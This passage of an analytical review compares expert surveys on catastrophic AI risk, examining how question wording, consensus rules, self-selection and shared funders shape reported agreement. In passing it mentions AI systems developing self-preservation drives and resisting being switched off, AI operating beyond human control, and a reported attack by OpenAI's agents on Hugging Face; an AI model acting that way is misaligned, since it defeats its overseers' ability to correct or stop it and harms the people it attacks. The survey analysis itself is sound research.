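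The drops were largest for risks that started high. The chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for AI that pursues its own goals. This could mean these risks are easier to reduce, but a risk that starts at 21% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 7%. According to the paper, its design can't separate the two explanations.

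People who rate a world with safeguards next to one without them will almost always rate the one with safeguards as safer. The size of the change may partly reflect habit. One panellist suspected this after noticing that the panel's ratings had shifted by about five points, and wondered whether people simply liked round numbers. Researchers could test this by giving each expert just one scenario, or by describing three policy packages of increasing strength and checking whether the ratings change with the strength of the package.

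Neither scenario is quite a forecast. The business-as-usual scenario assumes that nobody adds any safeguards for five years, so a headline that gives the count of 18 risks should also state that condition.

### How the panel's numbers compare with forecasters'

In forecasting tournaments, people compete to predict events. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from these tournaments that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of those estimates.

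The researchers reply that the definitions differ. One tournament counted only events that killed 800 million people, while their study counted a million deaths or a purely financial loss. This could explain much of the gap, because an AI-enabled cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. These figures are not enough to calculate how much it explains, because the two groups answered different questions.

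They also say that the panel's answers were within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is a loose standard, since 2% and 20% would count as consistent. The example they cite is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its threshold for deaths was far lower than the panel's and its threshold for financial losses was twice as high, so the two estimates aren't closely comparable.

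The researchers accept that their experts may be less accurate than forecasters with good records. Previous work found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than these forecasters do. The researchers still chose specialists because most forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This justifies the ranking better than the percentages, but the ranking also has a weakness, because a different group rated each risk and people may specialise in whatever worries them most.

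One question avoided that problem by letting all the experts choose the risks that most concerned them, up to three of the 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although specialists in that risk had ranked it 20th for severity. No risk was a top concern for even a third of the panel, so three rounds did not produce agreement on priorities.

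Asking a group of forecasters the study's question, with the same definition and scenarios, would give a cleaner comparison. If they also gave dangerous capabilities about 20%, the definition would explain most of the gap.

### Who is responsible

The panel held general-purpose AI developers and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) most responsible. The median responsibility rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for developers on nearly all the risks, and for governance actors on most of them. People affected by AI systems had a median of only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly all. The panel rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

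Experts rated each actor separately, so they could hold both developers and regulators "primarily responsible" for the same risk. The result doesn't show who should act when each is waiting for the other. Asking experts to divide 100 points among the seven actors would have forced them to choose between actors.

"Responsible" also combined three ideas: who has a duty to act, who is able to act, and whose actions contribute to the harm. One panellist rated governance actors as minimally responsible for fraud because they thought holding regulators responsible for it was like holding judges responsible for crimes. Others gave governance actors high ratings because those actors have a duty to protect the public. Panellists who gave opposing ratings might still want the same law. The researchers observe that evidence could settle many disagreements about vulnerability, while disagreements about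 responsibility often depend on values.

A variant of the method, the policy Delphi, is better suited to such questions. It separates questions of fact from questions of preference and can test assumptions without requiring the panel to agree. In one such study of AI governance, experts rated how probable, desirable and important various policies were. A regulator could use these ratings to see which policies experts wanted but did not expect.

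The case for enforceable rules is the authors' argument, based partly on the competitive pressure developers face, although MIT presents the need for such rules as one of three implications that "experts point to". Individual panellists did call for regulation, but the survey did not ask the panel to choose between regulation, liability, insurance and voluntary action. The paper itself says its data can't show how best to hold each actor accountable.

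### When the panel counted as agreeing

The paper gives its consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility in three versions. The methods section has the one explained at the start, with 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. The results section and the supplement's captions mention only the 90%, and the supplement's account of the design lowers the other requirement to more than 50%. The choice matters, as these invented panels of 20 show:

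| Answers | Within one point of median | On median | 90% rule only (results section) | Plus over 60% on median (methods section) | Plus over 50% on median (supplement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve 5s, six 4s, two 3s | 90% | 60% | Consensus | No consensus | Consensus |
| Fifteen 5s, two 4s, three 2s | 85% | 75% | No consensus | No consensus | No consensus |
| Nine 4s, two 3s, nine 2s | 100% | 10% | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |

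The last panel is split between high and low ratings, with almost nobody in the middle, and still passes if only the 90% rule applies.

The 90% requirement should also be easier to meet when the median is 3 than when it is 5, because answers of 2, 3 and 4 are all within a point of 3, while only 4 and 5 are within a point of 5. Yet for actors' vulnerability, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the actor–risk pairs with a median of 5 and on just 14% of those with a median of 3.

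Arithmetic may explain part of this. Since nobody can answer above 5, the median can only be 5 if more than half the panel chose 5. A pair with a median of 5 therefore automatically meets the supplement's 50% requirement and is already close to 60%. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half the panel chose 3, as the last panel in the table shows.

The rest is probably real disagreement. If the researchers applied only the 90% rule, more than a tenth of the experts chose 1 or 5 in 86% of the pairs with a median of 3. Under either stricter version, some of those pairs could have failed only because answers were spread over 2, 3 and 4. A table showing the share of experts who chose each answer would let readers apply whichever rule they prefer. Without one, "moderately vulnerable" is best read as the middle of a range of opinions.

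### A text that contributors negotiate

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research came from a different process, which began with a conference in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the text, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, government AI safety institutes and universities. The report describes a high level of agreement on research priorities, but contributors did not score them, so there are no figures for how many supported each one or how strongly.

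A negotiated text contains only what nobody blocked, so it can leave out priorities that most contributors support. If 30 of 100 contributors want a priority, 65 don't mind and five mildly dislike it, it will probably stay in. If 90 want another priority but a government whose backing the organisers need rejects it, it may be dropped. Readers would then see only the first, although the second had three times the support. An anonymous Delphi survey would show how much support each had.

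A text can, however, include conditions and explanations that a rating leaves out. For example, the Singapore report says that the science on AI-generated sexual abuse material is comparatively mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A funder could not learn that from an "importance" score of 4.6. Contributors also put their names to the document, which makes it useful in diplomacy because Chinese and American officials can both point to people from their own countries who helped write it.

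The 2026 edition added society's resilience to AI failures and misuse as a fourth main area of research, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The stated reason is that growing numbers of incidents show prevention isn't enough. A funder can't tell from this whether most contributors would move money from prevention to resilience or merely didn't object to a new chapter. The organisers could find out by asking contributors to anonymously divide a fixed research budget among the four areas before they start work on the next edition.

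## Comparing specialists with machine learning researchers

The experts on the 2026 Delphi panel had all worked on AI governance or risk, but most machine learning researchers have not. A legislator who hears that specialists expect problems from AI may reasonably ask whether the rest of the field agrees.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, specialists and machine learning researchers should answer the same question in the same year, and readers should know how each group was recruited. Müller and Bostrom came close to this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for which they sent one short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Differences in wording could not explain any disagreement between those groups, but differences in who chose to reply could. Most later comparisons have to combine separate surveys with different questions.

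The gap between specialists' forecasts and those of machine learning researchers depends heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled researchers who publish AI papers since 2016. In December 2024 it asked them when there would be a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, and AI Impacts is not sure why the two differ so much. The median attendee at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave 2033 for AI that could do more than 90% of jobs, which is nine years earlier than the researchers' date for tasks and 65 years earlier than their date for occupations.

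### The chance of catastrophe

The summit survey and the latest AI Impacts survey are also the most comparable on catastrophic risk. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The table also includes the previous AI Impacts survey and a 2021 poll of people working on long-term AI risk.

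| Asked | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | None | 30% | About 40% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI authors | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI authors | Same as in 2023 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
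| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

At least half of the summit attendees put the chance at 25% or more, as did 26% of the 1,489 AI authors who answered any of the three versions of the question. Specialists are probably more worried, but these figures aren't enough to tell by how much. The summit survey came 14 months later, after a period of fast progress. It asked about the chance by a deadline, which should have lowered the answers, but its headline result doesn't specify AI as the cause, which could have raised them.

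The AI authors' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but their mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if slightly fewer had done so. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a similar explanation for a difference between two of its questions, whose medians lay near the divide between 5% and 10%.

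The 2021 poll is useful mainly as history. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, reports that about 117 people received it, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, where he worked. Its other question was about the chance that too little technical safety research would make the future "drastically worse than it could have been", and the median answer was 20%. That wording covers much more than extinction. One respondent who answered 20% pointed out that a future far better than the present could still qualify, and said they would have given a lower number if the question had covered only terrible futures.

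Specialists also disagreed with one another far more than the two groups' medians differed, with answers to the 2021 poll ranging from about 2% to 98%. Bensinger, himself an insider, overestimated how worried his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the question about too little research. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 (58%) did.

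Some non-specialists also give high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% range, above the summit attendees' 25%. The question had an added qualification, and respondents chose from ranges instead of typing a number. The researchers also point to self-selection, since people who spend an evening on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

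Self-selection can also raise the risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the true median risk estimate among AI authors is lower than the published one. However, the AI Impacts researchers think their 2024 sample contains too few people from frontier developers, which have been publishing less at the venues it drew on.

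Forecasters give much higher probabilities for a milder outcome. In mid-2026, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Comparing that 62% with the summit's 25% could make the specialists seem less worried, but the summit figure was for a more severe outcome.

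### Naming a worry and giving a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these surveys, with answers from 4,260 researchers collected in June and July 2024. Its abstract reports that only 3% "prioritise existential risks", which seems at first to contradict AI Impacts.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories and put 3.4% of them under existential risk. Nobody gave a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and is certain to flood elections with false information. If they all name false information as their main worry, a survey that asks for the probability of extinction will report a median of 10%, while this one will report that 0% prioritise existential risk.

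The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew the categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. With the 3.4%, these add up to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category, since the team could assign up to three to an answer. Existential risk was a minority concern however one counts it, but so was every other worry, including the most common, malicious use, at 10.6%.

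O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Their data support this only in part, because 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, so some may have had something fairly modest in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5% of them did so.

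The most similar question put to specialists was in the 2026 Delphi study, whose panel picked up to three top concerns from a list of 24. Both groups ranked deliberate harm first (called "weapons and cyberattacks" in one survey and "malicious use" in the other) and false information third. Concentration of power ranked second among the specialists but 13th among the AI researchers. Part of that gap may come from the list, because respondents can tick a concern they would not have thought to write down.

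O'Donovan and colleagues found their respondents through a preprint server and included scientists from other fields who apply AI. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The answers were nearly two years old when the paper appeared. A later poll by the news outlet Cybernews gives a different impression. Of the 103 published AI researchers it questioned in October 2026, 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Opinion may have shifted in two years, but people also call a risk plausible much more readily than they name it as their greatest worry.

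### Do people worry because they know more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to explain the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew several concepts from machine learning and AI safety. Everyone answered the same questions, so the survey meets two of the three conditions for a fair comparison.

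| Mean agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
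| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers differed most from the others on whether the risks are overstated and whether people could switch off a dangerous system. They differed much less on whether researchers should be concerned at all. People in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

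The first column almost certainly comes from seven people, because all nine of Field's averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh. Most of the seven had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study. The largest gaps are too wide to be due to chance, but seven safety researchers from a different programme might have answered differently.

Field describes two clusters of views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

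Field found that respondents who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others, but this doesn't show that people fall into two camps. Height and weight are also correlated, yet most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. A chart of each respondent's combined score would show whether there are two peaks or one broad middle.

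Respondents who knew more safety concepts were more worried. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew it better tended to be less inclined to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Another concept is scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

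Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, and that people start to worry once they learn why an AI system might resist being switched off. But worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and those who make a career of it learn its terms through their work. The seven safety researchers probably account for some of the link between familiarity and worry. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and roughly four of them thought we could always turn AI off. The seven averaged 1.29 on that statement, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, about four of the remaining 19 agreed (21%), and the gap between 21% and 41% could plausibly be due to chance in groups this small.

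Field's data also show that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue that if unfamiliarity explains a lack of worry, it could equally explain these respondents' concern.

An experiment within the survey could have helped settle the matter. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise may have been due to chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether years of study change people's minds.

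A stronger test would be to admit students by lottery to an oversubscribed semester-long course on AI safety, and survey those admitted and those turned away before and after it. If the admitted students became more worried than the others, learning the concepts would be the likely cause. All the applicants would already be interested in the subject, so the result might not hold for people who would never apply.

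The abstract's claim that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence is also wrong, because 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The tables show that 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the rest had heard the name. Of all respondents, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so many evidently accept the idea without knowing the term.

### Practices and regulation

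Surveys of machine learning researchers rarely ask about particular safety practices. The closest match with the 2023 specialist survey is a question about reviewing research for possible harms before publication. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report asking this of researchers with papers at two leading conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Such reviews had the support of 59% (20% agreed strongly and 39% somewhat), compared with 98% of the specialists surveyed in 2023.

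The two surveys were four years apart, and GPT-4 came out between them. The 2019 question also covered universities, so academics were judging a rule that would apply to their own papers, while the specialists were judging one for a handful of companies. Asking conference authors about companies and universities separately would show how much of the 39-point gap comes from including universities in the question.

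Zhang and colleagues also found that 68% of the conference authors they surveyed wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. At the 2026 summit, only 15% of attendees included technical safety research among the fields that most needed more resources. Summit attendees could pick only three of 14 fields, all concerned with reducing risk, while the conference authors could answer "more" without having to choose safety over anything else. The gap is therefore weak evidence that ordinary researchers care more about safety than the people who work on it.

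Specialists and machine learning researchers are most likely to have a real disagreement about open-source models. In 2023, 84% of the specialists agreed that developers should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe. A year later, most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". Someone who believes that developers can usually show that release is safe could agree with both statements. The researchers also did not define "open-source", and the disagreement may narrow if a question specifies what a company must release and what evidence it needs beforehand.

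The two groups look closer on slowing AI down. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing development. Almost 40% of the AI researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Both figures can be right if more than a tenth wanted development to stop. The poll had 103 respondents, so each share has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample was random. The poll also followed a summer of widely reported AI security incidents, so researchers might have been less keen on slowing down in 2024.

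Machine learning researchers also care who would enforce a rule. Zhang and colleagues asked them how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN scored above 2, the EU 1.98 and the UN 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. Answers to a survey question about whether developers should report to "a state body" may therefore depend heavily on whether respondents picture a scientific agency or the Pentagon.

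### Company staff and academics on automated AI research

Machine learning researchers also disagree among themselves, and the split between those at companies and those at universities may matter as much as the split between specialists and everyone else. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including seven at frontier developers, four who used to work at one, and nine academics. They asked about AI systems that do AI research, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster each time.

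Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the other risks. They disagreed about how close it was. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while more of the academics expected major obstacles, such as teaching a model to recognise which research ideas are worth pursuing.

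The interviewees explained this split in several ways. Company staff see unreleased progress firsthand, and one said that arguments against further progress had repeatedly proved false. Others noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. So the company researchers may be better informed, more credulous or both, and the interviews can't show which. The 2023 specialist survey, by contrast, provided no sound evidence that developer staff and outsiders differed overall.

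Interviewees were divided on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Others feared that a limit set too early would block useful work and that one set too late would be useless. One forecaster thought a deeper problem was that a precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, gradually stops matching the danger it is meant to capture, while a vague one is hard to apply.

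The interviewees' doubts may not conflict with the specialist surveys, because they concern details that the survey questions left out or assumed. In the first survey, 92% supported a pause if "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities appeared, but the question left that limit vague. In the second, most expected third-party risk thresholds to reduce several risks, but they were told to assume competent enforcement. Specialists might well raise the same objections if they had to specify the test, the score and the inspector.

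According to the abstract, almost all the interviewees favoured measures based on transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. The claim in the results section is weaker. Five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked, and the other interviewees may have supported both.

The interviewees were not typical machine learning researchers. The team invited 182 people, many because they had written about self-improving AI or attended related workshops. It found ten of the 25 interviewees through professional contacts and recommendations. An AI model sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts, and the first author developed the broader themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the comments the same way.

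A survey to compare specialists with other researchers should therefore record employers as well as fields. It could ask four groups the same ten questions in the same month: safety specialists at frontier developers, safety specialists elsewhere, other researchers at those developers, and other researchers elsewhere. With 50 people in each group, it could detect differences of about 20 percentage points between any two groups. That would be enough to test the 39-point gap on reviewing research before publication, but most of the 2023 gaps between company staff and academics were too small for a survey of this size to detect.

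## Judging whether agreement reflects a small, like-minded community

Surveying more groups helps only if the researchers look beyond people they already know. Critics suspect that researchers who survey AI safety specialists often don't. In their view, panel members work at a few organisations, rely on the same funders and share the same assumptions. Agreement of 98% in such a panel may mostly reflect whom the researchers invited.

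That charge combines three claims:

- The panels are narrow and leave out people who would have answered differently.
- The surveys are not independent, so several that agree count for little more than one.
- The view that the panels share is wrong.

A view shared across narrow panels and overlapping surveys may still be right. Suppose each of 51 specialists has a 70% chance of judging a practice correctly. The majority will be right more than 99% of the time if they judge independently, but only 70% of the time if they all took their opinion from the same paper. The panel then counts as one opinion instead of 51, but that opinion is still more likely to be right than wrong. To show that it is wrong, a critic needs evidence about the practice itself, such as a trial in which auditors miss planted flaws.

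### How narrow the panels are

Schuett and colleagues concede that the invitation list for their 2023 survey probably favoured people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 23 gave an affiliation with one of just six organisations: Google DeepMind, Oxford, Cambridge, UC Berkeley, Open Philanthropy, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Another worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. But the named respondents also included people from Harvard, the Brookings Institution and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

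The main result would hold even if all 41 people who didn't respond to the invitation opposed third-party audits, because 50 of the 92 invitees (54%) would still be in favour. Under the same assumption, support would be 51% for pausing when dangerous capabilities appear and 43% for registering large training runs. Nobody can do this calculation for people who were never invited, because nobody knows how many there are.

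Uuk and colleagues also found some of their experts through colleagues' recommendations and professional networks, although 47 of their 76 respondents worked outside AI safety. They suspect that the people most concerned about AI were more likely to reply. O'Brien and colleagues relied more on publication records but also mention possible "network bias", because recipients may have forwarded the survey to people they knew.

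### Links between the surveys

Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2024 surveys. The 2024 paper cites the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of its 27 measures, and as the only source for three of them, including the registration of training runs. The six measures that respondents most often put in their preferred ten are all among the 15. This may be because the 2023 survey already included the strongest ideas, or because respondents favoured ideas they had met before. Being in the earlier survey didn't guarantee support, since registration and safety drills were also in it and respondents chose them less often than chance would predict.

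When two surveys use the same list of practices, their results can agree on the merits of audits, but they can't independently confirm that audits belong on the list. A practice that the first team overlooked is more likely to be missing from the second survey too.

O'Brien and colleagues say that their method "draws inspiration" from the 2023 survey and that their results corroborate it. Borrowing a method doesn't push respondents towards the same answers, but asking many of the same people would weaken the corroboration. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents were anonymous, so outsiders can't measure the overlap. The teams also knew one another. Schuett and colleagues, for example, thank Michael Aird, who worked on the Rethink Priorities survey of strategic goals, for suggestions.

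Some of the funding also comes from the same organisations. Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey, and two of its staff, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, answered the 2023 survey. Three of the 2024 survey's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. O'Brien and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on controlling untrustworthy models, one of the research areas their respondents rated.

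A researcher whose next grant depends on one of three funders has a reason not to call the whole field misguided. None of this is evidence that a funder dictated anyone's answers, and funders may simply support people who already agree with them. Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure on researchers to agree, but they still miss people who left the field because nobody would fund them.

### What critics object to

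O'Donovan and colleagues work in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. They write that AI safety "has prioritised existential, long-term and speculative risks" over more immediate harms that fall unequally on different groups. They also advise scepticism towards anyone with "political or financial stakes" in a technology, which would include the developer staff who made up about half of the 2023 panel.

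They object to the questions in expert surveys as well as to who answers them. They mainly criticize the 2023 AI Impacts survey and its question about human extinction. They argue that asking such questions assumes researchers have privileged knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for people who see the risks differently. They say surveys that ask for predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research".

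Part of this criticism also applies to surveys about safety practices. Asking what "AGI labs" should do assumes that companies trying to build AGI are the right subject, so someone who considers AGI a marketing term may not answer. None of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey mentions discrimination, jobs or copyright, so a respondent who worried most about those had little chance to show it.

The objection to forecasting is weaker here, because people can support audits without believing that AI might cause extinction. They may, for example, want auditors to catch a model that discriminates against job applicants. In the 2024 panel, 79% expected audits to reduce bias.

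O'Donovan and colleagues also predict that marginalised groups of researchers will have different priorities. In their survey, almost everyone thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but women felt this more strongly than men. Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between men and women, though their panel was too small to rule out moderate differences.

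### Why researchers use narrow panels

Schuett and colleagues reply that their 92 invitees included many of the leading experts in a "relatively small field". This is a good defence for technical questions, because few people in 2023 had tested a model for dangerous capabilities. Asking a thousand others whether such tests were worthwhile would mostly have added guesses.

This defence is weaker for questions about how to run a company. A quarter of the 2023 panel answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, which is routine work for risk managers at banks and insurers. If a few of those managers had been on the panel, they could have said whether it helps.

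Safety-critical industries such as aviation also rely on small groups of specialists, many of whom trained together and have worked for the same few employers. Regulators ask aircraft engineers about wing inspections and aren't expected to survey physicists as well, but they can check the engineers' advice against accident records and test results. AI regulators have far less evidence to check advice against, so they have more reason to ask whether people outside the field reach the same conclusions.

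The 2024 survey allows a rough check of that kind. Forty-nine respondents included audits in their preferred ten. Even if all 29 AI safety specialists did so, at least 20 of the other 47 respondents (43%) did too, compared with 37% if they had picked at random. So the popularity of audits didn't depend entirely on AI safety specialists, although the researchers had found some of the other respondents through their own networks.

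### Whether outsiders agree

The 2026 Delphi panel was broader than the earlier ones. Saeri and colleagues invited people and also let them nominate themselves. Many panellists became co-authors, and the author list includes employees of banks and a telecoms company as well as AI safety organisations. Only two of the 33 named respondents from 2023 are on that list. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the analysis.

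The Delphi panel was still 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, so a panel can include more professions without including more sceptics. The panel also can't confirm the 2023 results, because it did not rate safety practices.

Surveying people whose careers are outside AI safety is a harder test of whether agreement extends beyond that community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of 111 US national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Nearly half serve or have served in the Defense Department, according to DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026). The 111 practitioners responded between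 30 April and 15 July 2026, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the think tank's chief executive as saying that 93% of these respondents had engaged with AI policy. The survey also had links to the AI safety community. The Future of Life Institute supported it, and Verman and Karlen (2026), in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*, credit the think tank and the institute with sharing the findings. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, co-authored the Delphi study. The respondents are still a better check on the specialists than the sponsorship might suggest, but the sponsor could have influenced the questions.

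| Subject | AI safety and governance specialists | National security practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI will arrive | Median of 2033 (2026 summit attendees) | Median best guess of 2032 |
| Leading threat | Weapons and cyberattacks, a top-three concern for 27% (2026 Delphi panel, 24 options) | Adversaries' misuse of AI, a top-three threat for 72% |
| Chance of catastrophe | Median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 (2026 summit attendees) | 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million people by 2050 |
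| Government oversight | 78% wanted developers to register large training runs with a state body (2023 panel) | 93% of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions wanted mandatory rules on AI cyber risks |

The two communities expect AGI at about the same time, and both rank deliberate attacks as the leading threat. The shares of people choosing that threat aren't comparable, because a longer list of options spreads choices more thinly.

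The 93% in favour of mandatory rules is about 39 people, but a Russian news report, *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), attributes the figure to all 111. It also reports that 85% wanted oversight before models reach advanced capabilities, a figure that may also come from a subgroup. Like the 2023 statements, a question about "mandatory regulations" doesn't specify what the rules would require or cost.

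The practitioners shared the specialists' concern about outside scrutiny and were more pessimistic about whether the government could provide it. One complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation". This was the headline finding of Geller (2026), *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*. It is also a reason to read the 2024 ratings cautiously, since they were based on the assumption that the regulator would be competent.

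The sharpest disagreement is over how likely a catastrophe is. If only 40% of the practitioners put the chance at 5% or more, their median was below 5%. Every summit attendee whose answers were published gave at least 5%. Some of the gap is explained by differences between the questions. The summit's question had a deadline 50 years later, and it counted a permanent loss of human control over the future, which could happen without the 10 million deaths that the practitioners were asked about.

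The Institute for Security and Technology asked practitioners to compare the chance of catastrophe with the highest chance they would accept in pursuit of US leadership in AI, and 61% said it was at or above their limit. If the same people answered this question and the one asking them to estimate the chance, at least 21% put it below 5% but still at or above their limit. So outsiders may support strict precautions without sharing the specialists' forecasts.

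The survey's organisers sometimes made the agreement sound stronger than it was. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but according to the press release, 33% expected that to happen with no way to regain control.

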